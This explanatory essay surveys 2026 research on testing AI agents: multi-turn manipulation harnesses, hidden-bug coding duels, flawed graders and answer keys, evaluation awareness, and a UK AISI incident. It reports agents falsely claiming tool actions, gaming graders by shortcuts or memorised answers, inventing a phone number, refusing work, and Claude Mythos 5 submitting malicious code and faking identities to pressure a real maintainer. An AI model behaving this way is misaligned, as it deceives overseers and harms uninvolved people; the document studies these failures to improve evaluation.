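Most injection tests give the attacker one chance in each conversation, but a person can argue with an agent for an hour. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) presents open-source software that tests an agent under pressure over many turns. A planner model chooses from a library of traps, such as impersonating someone in authority or inventing a company policy. A second model works these into a conversation and increases the pressure based on the agent's replies. Three simulated jurors, one strict, one lenient and one contrarian, then score the whole record out of ten.

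In Bousetouane's first experiments, conversations lasted 25 turns. One coding agent refused several attempts to extract a protected data structure and then gave it away on the last turn, so a single-turn test would have missed the failure. A medical agent reported that it had passed a case to a clinician and added a note to the file, but its tool-call log showed neither action. A grader that read only the agent's reply would have missed the false report.

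Bousetouane also tried replacing the large evaluator model with Gemma 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. In seven of eight combinations of agent and field of work, the two evaluators' scores differed by at most 0.4 points. In the eighth, a customer-support agent, the small evaluator gave 9.0 and the large one 6.6. That 6.6 was the large evaluator's lowest score for any agent, so the small evaluator failed to identify the weakest agent in the experiment. It could be useful for frequent, low-compute checks, but a high score from it is not a good reason to approve an agent.

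A larger study, *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), used the same software for 470 conversations of 50 turns each in finance, healthcare and coding. Its name refers to human experts, who write the traps and scoring rules in advance instead of reviewing every conversation. The typical score fell from 7.76 with Gemma 4B as the evaluator to 6.27 with the largest evaluator, GPT-OSS 120B. Bousetouane attributes this to larger models being stricter judges. But the evaluator also applies the pressure, so the larger models may have been more skilful attackers as well. Either way, a score can't be interpreted without knowing which evaluator produced it.

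Some findings don't depend on a juror's opinion. In one conversation, an agent claimed on 8 of 50 turns to have done something it had made no tool call for. A financial agent that was supposed to log every substantive discussion made 10 log entries for 40 turns that contained such discussion. Another financial agent scored about 9 for resisting manipulation but only 4 for task success, because it failed to complete a legitimate payment connected with hospice care.

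Bousetouane, the only author of both papers, works for ProofAgent.ai, which maintains the software. Nobody has checked the scores or the traps against a team of human attackers working on the same agents. The experiments show that the method finds real failures, but not how many it misses.

### Coding agents that set tasks for each other

A library of traps, like any fixed test, can become too easy as agents improve. *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues at Singapore Management University, 2026) tries to avoid this by having coding agents write the tests. One agent adds a new feature to a real software project, hides a bug in it and writes secret tests that detect the bug. All the visible tests still pass. A fresh session of the same agent must then find and repair the bug without hints, which shows that the task is solvable. The opposing agent reviews the change as if it came from an outside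 contributor, without being told that there is a bug. It wins if its corrected version passes the visible and secret tests. The two agents then swap roles.

The tournament had 11 combinations of model and harness and 1,500 turns. The author produced a valid task for 1,219 of them. The reviewer won 85% of those turns, and the hidden bug got through in 158. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best author in a simple harness called mini-swe-agent, winning 27.3% of its turns as author. In Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, the same model won only 7.3%. The harness a tester chooses can therefore greatly affect how dangerous an attacking model appears.

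To see whether more capable models write harder tasks, Minn and colleagues had one agent attempt tasks written by three successive versions of the GLM model. It failed 1 of 12 tasks by the oldest version, none of 13 by the next and 6 of 14 by the newest. This is encouraging for a test that is supposed to get harder as agents improve, but the sample is small and covers one model family, and the whole increase came with the newest version. An agent that is good at finding bugs also may not be good at hiding them. GPT-5.5 was the best reviewer in the tournament, yet a separate reference agent failed its tasks only once in 13 tries in each of GPT-5.5's two harnesses.

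Tests decide the winner, so the result doesn't depend on a model's opinion, though an agent can write a bad test. Minn and colleagues checked by hand 50 of the 158 bugs counted as missed. The reviewer had missed the bug in 45 cases, the secret test had rejected a valid repair in three, and two were unclear.

Requiring authors to repair their own bugs also limits how hard the tasks can get. A real saboteur can hide a bug that they could never have found themselves, so SWE-Duel probably understates what a hostile contributor could get past a reviewing agent. It also doesn't test prompt injection, since the hidden bugs damage the software and don't try to take control of the reviewer. A company whose agent reviews code from strangers would have to test that separately.

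## What should count as a failure, and can the grading be trusted?

Almost every result on agents depends on a grader, which may be a program, a person or another model. The grader can misjudge the work. SWE-Duel's hidden tests, for example, sometimes rejected a valid repair. A grader can also judge the work correctly but miss damage the agent did along the way.

### What a final-outcome grade misses

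Suppose a user asks an agent to move a review meeting to 11 o'clock. The agent moves it, but also sends people at other companies new invitations that the user didn't ask for. A program that checks only the new meeting time would still pass the run. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark of 201 tasks with traps of this kind. In 45 of them, the request is ambiguous. For example, a user asks the agent to forward an email from Alice, and the thread contains two that fit. The agent should ask which one the user means, and forwarding either without asking counts as an unauthorised action.

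In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do the work correctly but unsafely. They grouped more than 10 million requests that people had made to personal AI assistants and built 100 everyday tasks from the most common kinds, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a freight bill. Each task comes with a realistic workspace that typically has about 190 files, some out of date or contradictory. The team ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task in every combination. One model didn't work in one harness, so there were 53,100 runs in total.

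Most tasks have a list of true-or-false criteria. Some concern correctness, such as whether the agent chose a restaurant that is open. Others concern safety, such as whether its reply to a clinic avoided revealing a private calendar entry. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 90 of the tasks, opening the files that the agent had created or changed and deciding one criterion at a time. Programs graded the other ten.

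In ShellBench, released on 24 November 2026, 26,151 runs met every correctness criterion, but 2,589 of them (9.9%) failed a safety criterion. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) takes its title from this result. A tester who graded only correctness would have counted those unsafe runs as successes. In an appendix that adds seven more models, the rate ranges from 4.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 23.0% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

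Some failures are clearly serious. In the freight task, 214 of 531 submissions recommended paying a bill twice or paying a wrong amount. Other failures are closer to incomplete answers. Among the tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan for collecting a child from school. Of the 531 submissions, 422 failed it, including any that didn't mention the child. Koc and colleagues think omission alone is enough to fail six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in these tasks.

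An agent that produces nothing can look unsafe for the same reason. Gemini 4 Carbon failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of its runs, but the rate drops to 15.8% without the runs that failed every criterion, which probably produced no work to grade. This problem affects the 9.9% figure less because that figure counts only runs that did the work correctly.

An inactive agent can also look safer than it is. *ClawsBench* (2026) tests agents on office tasks and gives a negative score for a safety violation. Without the benchmark's optional guidance, all but one combination of model and harness had violations in at most 2.3% of safety trials, but 39% to 61% of tasks, depending on the model, never succeeded. A violation rate therefore needs a task success rate next to it, just as an attack success rate does.

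Being both correct and safe on every task is harder still. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) jointly tested three agents for data leaks in 12 realistic tasks, with nobody attacking the agents. None was fully correct and fully safe across all 12. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often agents leak data, but the results show that leaks can happen without an attacker.

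### Probability and severity

Koc and colleagues record a safety criterion only as met or not met, so revealing a shipping address counts as much as paying a false invoice. Engineers usually treat risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. Rabanser and colleagues do the same in the Princeton study, using two scores. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. The harm score covers only the tasks in which it did break one, and equals 1 minus the average severity. A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If the agent breaks several rules in one task, the worst violation sets the weight. The safety score combines the two:

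$$\text{Safety} = 1 - (1 - \text{compliance}) \times (1 - \text{harm score}).$$

If an agent breaks a rule in 10 tasks out of 100, with an average severity of 0.5, its compliance is 0.9, its harm score is 0.5 and its safety score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95.

Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of the overall reliability score and treat safety as a hard constraint, so that no improvement elsewhere can make up for a decline. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Its safety score would be 0.99. If safety were one of four equal parts of the overall score, those catastrophes would lower the total by only 0.0025, and a gain of 0.01 in predictability would offset that loss.

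Even on its own, the safety score can hide a catastrophe, because it is also an average. Imagine two agents that each handle 1,000 tasks:

| | Violations | Severity weight | Safety score | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 small refund errors | 0.25 | 0.980 | $10 | $800 |
| Agent B | 1 deleted database | 1 | 0.999 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Agent B has the better safety score, but the harm it causes costs 1,250 times as much. The score is misleading here because the highest weight is only four times the lowest, while the actual harms differ by a factor of 100,000. A company could replace the weights with its own cost estimates. It would still want a separate count of severe violations, since one deleted database may put it out of business.

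On τ-bench's airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues used a model to check the full record of each run for four kinds of violation: changing a booking without authorisation, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping an identity check, and letting a customer persuade the agent to depart from the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models tested. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and high-severity violations were rare.

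An airline can limit the damage from wrong amounts fairly easily, for example by requiring a person to approve any refund above $200. The damage from a skipped identity check is harder to undo, because a stranger may already have the customer's data.

### When the answer key is wrong

A grader can check the agent's work against the right standard and still be wrong because the standard contains a mistake. The Princeton team left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found wrong answers in the key for some and ambiguous instructions in others.

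Rabanser and colleagues found that all agents were much more accurate on the clean set than on the full set, and almost all scored better on safety and predictability. Suppose an agent really succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence. If the answer key rejected correct work on all 24 faulty tasks, the agent would score only 42% on the full set and look badly overconfident, even though its confidence would match its results on the clean set.

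Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. One likely reason is that an agent fails every run of a task with an impossible answer key. Those repeated failures count as consistent, so removing such tasks can lower the agent's consistency score while raising its accuracy.

One wrong number in a grader can fail an agent that did its task correctly. In a task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a customer asked an agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The remaining flights cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), the agent took all five expected actions and left the database in the correct state. It still failed, because the grader searched its reply for "1628", a total that included the flights the customer had just cancelled.

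These errors are common outside customer service too. In the BIRD benchmark, models translate questions into database queries. *SALUS* (2026) manually reviewed 200 tasks chosen at random from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set and found errors in 68, or 34%. The error rate for the full set is probably between 27% and 41%. The BIRD team had published corrections in November 2025 after its own manual review, but they left 47 of the 68 faulty tasks unchanged.

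### Tests that reject good work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent sees a problem description and the project's code, and passes if its change satisfies tests it can't see. For a year and a half, AI companies used the benchmark as a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores.

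OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions |
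| Tests too wide: they check for work that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The description covers one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which a model had often failed. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If no agent could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the remaining gap to 100% was a poor measure of how well they could code.

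This way of choosing problems was suited to finding tests that reject good work. Tests that accept bad work would mostly be among the other 362 problems, which o3 passed consistently. Wrongly accepted work is the greater danger in high-stakes use, because a company that overrates an agent may put faulty code into a payment system, whereas underrating it means losing some of the benefit.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove these flaws, and three experts independently reviewed each problem. Like the BIRD team's corrections, the flaws that remained show that one round of human review can miss many errors.

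### Passing by a shortcut

An agent can also pass the grading without doing the work, in the simplest case by doing nothing. In some of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer requests something that the airline's policy forbids, so the database should end up unchanged. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, criticised τ-bench for counting empty responses to such tasks as successes. A useful agent would explain the refusal to the customer.

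Other shortcuts take more skill. An agent that has to write a test for a bug can write one that always passes. An agent with web access can look up a benchmark's answers, and the Princeton team found that its own GAIA harness allowed this. An agent may also remember a solution from training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the audit considered almost impossible. For one of them, its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. The hidden tests required that detail, but the problem description left it out.

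A shortcut distorts reliability scores more than a lucky guess does. A lucky guess will probably fail on the next run, but a shortcut can work every time, giving the agent a pass^k of 100% on a task it has never done. Someone has to read what the agent did to catch the shortcut.

### How good are model judges?

Programs that check the final state of a database or run tests on code return the same result every time and cost almost nothing to run, but they catch only the failures their programmers thought to check for. People can notice a tactless email or an unnecessary risk, but they are slow and expensive. Many benchmark builders now use a model as the judge because it can grade open-ended work at scale, so the judge's error rate matters a great deal.

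Koc and colleagues measured this for ShellBench. Human annotators made 290 of the judge's decisions again without seeing its verdicts, and reached a usable answer on 278. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with them 89.9% of the time. The agreement was much weaker when the judge reported a safety violation:

| Judge's verdict | Decisions checked | Annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, all criteria | 198 | 186 (94%) |
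| Fail, all criteria | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Pass, safety criteria only | 84 | 81 (96%) |
| Fail, safety criteria only | 17 | 10 (59%) |

Despite the 96% in the third row, the judge finds only about half of the real safety violations, because it passes safety criteria so often that even a small error rate adds up. It passed 94% of them across the whole benchmark. Out of 1,000 safety decisions, it would therefore report about 60 violations, of which about 35 would be real. It would pass the other 940, and at the error rate in the sample, about 34 of those would be violations that it missed. The total it reports (60) would still be close to the real total (69).

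If this is right, ShellBench's overall violation rate may be roughly correct even though many individual verdicts are wrong. A company could use such a judge to estimate how often its agent breaks rules, but not to decide which payments to reverse. The estimate is rough because it depends on 17 reported violations and three missed ones. The share of reported violations that are real could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths.

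Errors on single criteria also add up over a whole task. Koc and colleagues pass a submission only if it meets every criterion, and a typical task has seven or eight. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of the criteria that submissions met, and its errors were independent, it would reject about 15% of perfect submissions with eight criteria. The team has not measured accuracy on whole submissions. In a separate check, when the judge repeatedly graded 40 unchanged submissions, six received both a pass and a fail.

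GPT-6.1 Sol was also one of the 12 models in the comparison, and it averaged 61.4%, half a point behind Claude Fable 5.2. A judge may favour work that resembles its own, so a gap that small isn't enough to tell which model is better. Koc and colleagues mention combining judges from different model families as an alternative.

The judge can be even less stable if it also writes the scoring criteria. In LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use, a model both writes and applies them. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* found that random variation in both steps made the results unstable. ShellBench avoids variation in the criteria because people wrote them in advance.

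### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Code can pass every test and still be unwanted. The coding company Cognition tries to account for this with FrontierCode, which grades an agent's change by whether the person responsible for the project would merge it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each.

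In one task, an agent had to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The program printed the same text, so a test of its output would have passed. But if someone later changed where the new function sends its messages, the first line of a long warning would go to a different place from the rest. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject the change.

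FrontierCode combines several graders. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. FrontierCode also catches empty tests by running the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they have to fail. Other programs check that the agent changed only what it needed to, and a model judges style and readability. If a valid solution uses different names from the reference, a model adapts the tests to fit. This avoids the narrow tests of SWE-bench Verified but brings back some risk of model error.

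Maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if they would reject a change for failing it alone. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero. Any other solution's score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. This resembles the Princeton team's hard constraint on safety. It also avoids a weakness in ShellBench, where all criteria count equally. In ShellBench's restaurant task, 522 of 531 submissions chose the right restaurant, but 331 failed only because they did not name the files they had used. Those 331 received the same grade as a submission that recommended a closed restaurant.

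Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks and stricter standards than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra's from 53.3% to 42.8%, and Grok 4.7's from 47.6% to 28.6%. Six models that had scored within 8 points of each other were now spread over 22. Stricter grading may have exposed differences that the old version hid, but the tasks changed at the same time, so we can't separate the two effects using these scores. A score of 45.5% also doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes, because changes that clear the blockers can earn partial credit.

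The evidence for the quality of Cognition's grading comes from Cognition itself, which sells a coding agent. Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement, but they describe it in one place as fewer wrongly accepted solutions than SWE-bench Pro and in another as fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and labels the previous version of FrontierCode "Not enough info" in its entry *FrontierCode 1.1*. The maintainers wrote their criteria in advance and don't review each submission, so the grading could still accept a solution that they would reject for a reason they had not foreseen.

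### Checks for a benchmark builder

Zhu and colleagues' checklist separates two requirements. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability that the task is supposed to test, and the grade should show whether the agent really completed it. The GAIA harness that made agents fail every task with an Excel file broke the first requirement, and a test that accepts an empty response breaks the second. Several inexpensive checks can find violations of both:

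- Run an agent that does nothing and one that returns an empty answer. If either passes a task, the builder needs to find out why.
- Try to cheat. The authors of each FrontierCode task had to imitate a lazy or hostile programmer and look for a wrong solution that passes. Cognition also had its own coding agent, Devin, look for ways to cheat.
- Write a correct solution that differs from the reference. If it fails, the tests are too narrow. FrontierCode's authors also wrote four solutions of different quality for each task, to see whether the scores put them in a sensible order.
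- Have experts review a random sample of tasks, as the *SALUS* researchers did. Reviewing only the tasks that agents fail will miss most of the tests that are too lenient.
- Read the records of runs, including successful ones. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives a procedure for deciding whether a failed τ-bench run was the agent's fault or the benchmark's. It checks whether the agent followed the written policy and then whether it reasonably followed the user's instructions. The procedure stops if the run passed, so shortcuts and side effects need a separate search.
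- Score the same runs again under different rules. When Koc and colleagues left out the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, the Codex harness moved from fourth place to first. A ranking that depends this much on the rules is a poor reason to choose one harness over another.
- Grade some submissions several times, and compare the judge with people separately for passes and failures, and for safety and correctness.

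The last check needs more decisions than builders may expect, because violations are rare. A random sample of 300 of ShellBench's safety decisions would contain only about 18 reported violations, but people would have to check nearly 100 to estimate what share are real to within ten percentage points. Drawing them directly from the decisions the judge marked as failures is much quicker. People can then check a separate sample of the decisions it passed to estimate how many violations it missed.

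## Do test results carry over to real use?

Even when a grader judges every run correctly, a test score can mislead a company deciding whether to use an agent. The tasks may not measure the ability the company needs, or the agent may behave differently in real use.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 coding problems that OpenAI stopped reporting, can illustrate both problems. Its scores are supposed to show how well an agent fixes faults in real software. Construct validity is the degree to which they measure that rather than, say, how well the model recalls published fixes. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other tasks, users and conditions. The problems come from popular open-source Python projects such as Django and scikit-learn (Digital Applied, 2026). An agent might be excellent at repairing those projects and still struggle with a bank's private payment system,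 because its model wasn't trained on any public discussion of that code. The benchmark would then have good construct validity for repairing open-source Python, but poor external validity for the bank.

### How often benchmark builders justify their claims

For a study of construct validity, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024. The experts recorded what each benchmark's builders had done to support their claims:

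| What the builders did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

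A benchmark could count toward the 53.4% even if the only evidence of its validity was its builders' suggestion that their design captured what users want better than earlier ones did, so the figure doesn't mean that about half of the benchmarks are valid. Fewer than a third compared their results with a more realistic setting, which is the closest the review comes to a check of external validity.

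At least 27% of the test builders took some of their questions from whatever source was convenient. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that people sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which are harder for models.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops in 2024, before most of the agent tests now in use appeared. It gives reason to be suspicious of benchmark claims in general, but a company would still have to examine the particular benchmark it relies on.

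### Why scores come out too high

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that the same benchmark can overstate agents' abilities in some ways and understate them in others. Several of these researchers also worked on the Princeton reliability study.

One cause of inflated scores is contamination, where test questions or close paraphrases of them get into a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is probably contaminated. According to Digital Applied, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% in June 2026, or 475 of 500 problems. OpenAI's audit had found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems. Even if Fable 5 solved all 418 of the others, it must also have passed at least 57 of the 82. An agent may be able to pass some of those honestly, since a careful programmer can sometimes guess a function's name from the project's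 conventions. But an agent that remembered the published fix would pass them more easily, and the score can't show which happened.

A tester can check for contamination by using a newer version of the same test. Epoch AI did this with Slay the Spire, a nearly ten-year-old strategy video game that people have written about at length online. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out in 2026. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, though, so the rise doesn't prove much by itself. Top human players also do better in the sequel, winning about 95% of games compared with an estimated 85% in the original. Their odds of winning improved by a factor of about 3.4, and Astra's by about 2.6. If Astra had depended heavily on memorised strategy, its odds should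 have improved much less than theirs. The comparison is rough, because the human players have had far more practice at the original.

Scores can be too high even when no question has leaked. To grade a task automatically, a benchmark builder has to specify exactly what counts as success, and a developer can then train a model on thousands of similar tasks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some platforms, such as Harbor, are used for both testing and training models. A model may become very good at these tasks without becoming equally good at the work they are supposed to represent, and it can even get worse at that work. For example, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will score better on a multiple-choice medical exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers, but a doctor would want it to admit when it doesn't know.

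Precise tasks also leave out much of what makes real work go wrong. In the Replit case, for example, a benchmark builder would probably have mentioned the shared database in the task description or set up two databases, so the agent would never have faced the situation in which it did the damage.

### Why scores come out too low

An agent that can do a task may still fail it because of an obstacle unrelated to the ability being measured, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep programs out) or a limit on how many requests it can send.

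Refusals can also make a test score a poor guide to real use. The testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Fable 5 refused a question, Vals AI gave it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The combined score was 93.18%, the second highest. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score would be 55.56%, in 94th place, if refusals counted as failures. The lower score is a poor measure of what Fable 5 knows about science, but it is the better forecast for a laboratory that plans to use Fable 5 without a second model, because the laboratory would run into the same refusals.

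Weak elicitation also lowers scores. Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, the harness and computing power, and it can be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues mention an experiment in which Anthropic used Claude agents to build a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, at a cost of about $20,000. Few testers could afford to repeat that hundreds of times, so benchmarks tend to use cheaper tasks with smaller budgets.

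The harness alone can make a large difference to a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but it scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

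Which model looks better also depends on the setup. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. That is about 9 points above the earlier GPT-6 Astra's score under the same conditions, but 21 points below Astra's score on the adapted setup. MindStudio, which sells software for building agents, complained in September that OpenAI's launch chart compared Astra's 99.9%, achieved with an adapter, with the scores of older models tested under less favourable conditions.

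The adapter used in September let the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio doesn't consider this unfair in itself, because OpenAI's own products may normally do the same. The higher score is therefore more relevant to a company that uses Astra through such a product, and the lower score to one that has built a harness without this kind of memory. A regulator who wants to know what a determined user could do with the model should look at the best setup anyone has found. All of these scores are weak evidence of reliability in jobs other than solving puzzles.

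### Tests in the open world

Kapoor and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with "open-world evaluations", in which an agent works on one or a few long tasks, usually involving real websites, customers or services. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Testers then study the record of its actions in detail instead of relying on a single score.

For their own first evaluation, the researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. The coding was easy. They wanted to see whether the agent could handle the bureaucracy, which included signing certificates, a privacy policy, screenshots and Apple's forms. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in an open harness called OpenClaw, with its own virtual computer, an email account and broad permissions.

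The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth time, the agent had lost track of where to find its login details. The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied, although partway through it found a cheaper way to do this on its own.

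The success shows that an agent can get an app through Apple's review with very little help. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published, because someone could use the same method to submit apps in bulk. One success doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, since an agent that manages this once in five tries could easily have produced the same result. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that evaluations like this one can't cleanly rank models, because two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. Apple's approval also doesn't show that the app was good, since the app had a sound switch that did nothing.

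The most useful finding for high-stakes work came from the logs. One of Apple's forms required a phone number, and the agent made one up. Earlier in the same evaluation, it had asked for help when it couldn't find its login details. Kapoor and colleagues think it is hard to predict whether an agent will ask for help or invent something. This problem was found in a single run, and a company could now test for it repeatedly, using many forms that require information the agent doesn't have.

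### Does the agent know that it is in a test?

Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they were evaluating it and that avoidable requests for help would count against it. They suspect this encouraged it to invent the phone number. Agents often work out on their own that they are in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Claude Fable 5.2 did so on Vending-Bench.

Kapoor and colleagues disclosed the test partly because concealment is getting harder. They also think awareness of being tested matters less when measuring capability, since an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whatever it believes about the situation. That is right about successes, but failures are harder to interpret because an agent that suspects a trap may do badly at work it can do well.

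An agent's awareness that it is being tested is a bigger problem when the test is of whether it will misbehave. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes such tests as much harder than capability tests, because the tester has to find out what a model will do when it has the opportunity. Many reliability tests have the same difficulty. An agent may respect a code freeze during a test because it recognises the test, then ignore one in real use.

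Testers can measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks artificial. This takes little effort, but it misses cases where the model recognises a test and doesn't write that down. Testers can also ask the model to sort a mix of records from tests and real use. If it does better than chance, it can tell the difference when asked, though it may not consider the question otherwise. To learn whether awareness changes an agent's behaviour, a tester has to run the same task with different cues, such as adding a statement to some runs that the people involved are real.

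A model can also get a clean result because it refused the work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company. They confirmed no case of sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to do some of the work. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so those runs provide little evidence about whether it would.

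### The incident of July 2026

An AISI test in July 2026 led to a direct experiment on what a model does when told that its target is real. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and on 28 July it discovered that some agents had acted against real people and organisations. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI's count of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

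During an AISI cyber test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the maintainer rejected the code and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the safeguards against hacking, and it had not told the models to stay off the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

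Mythos 5's conduct would be less worrying if the model thought that everything around it was part of an exercise. To test this, AISI's researchers reran the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked the model about the situation separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

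So a mistaken belief that the target was fictional is unlikely to be the main explanation. It's still possible, because the model may not have believed the statement, since a test designer could write the same words about an invented person. The separate questions matter more for testing an agent's judgment, because Mythos 5 often gave the right answer when asked about the attack. A tester who relied on a questionnaire could have concluded that the model would not carry it out.

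AISI also replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often and more often wrote that they were in a test. Anthropic may have improved how its models behave, or the newer models may behave well because they recognise the scenario. Comparing attack rates between runs where a model mentioned a test and runs where it didn't would help distinguish these explanations, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

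Anthropic published its own analysis the same month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This judgment is more persuasive than a favourable one would have been, because a company has an interest in excusing its own model. Anthropic also distinguishes the case from four earlier incidents in which Claude reached the real internet during another organisation's tests. According to Anthropic, the testers in those incidents had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

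The ten runs in 122 come from a single hacking challenge, several models and unusual permissions, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations, so they can't be used to estimate how often such agents attack people in ordinary use. The incident does establish that a model can attack a real person without being told to. It also shows a drawback of more realistic tests, which can involve people who, like the maintainer, haven't agreed to take part. AISI has since started adding live monitoring and tighter network controls to its tests. In October, agents in another company's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, according to an incident report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

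### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Giving an agent real work is a more direct way to learn whether it can do that work. In an earlier article, Epoch AI wrote that researchers mostly track what benchmarks can easily measure, which it compared to searching under a streetlight. It proposed giving up some rigour and testing models on tasks that people regularly do at work.

Epoch did this on a larger scale in October 2026, with 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating data centres and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would have. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

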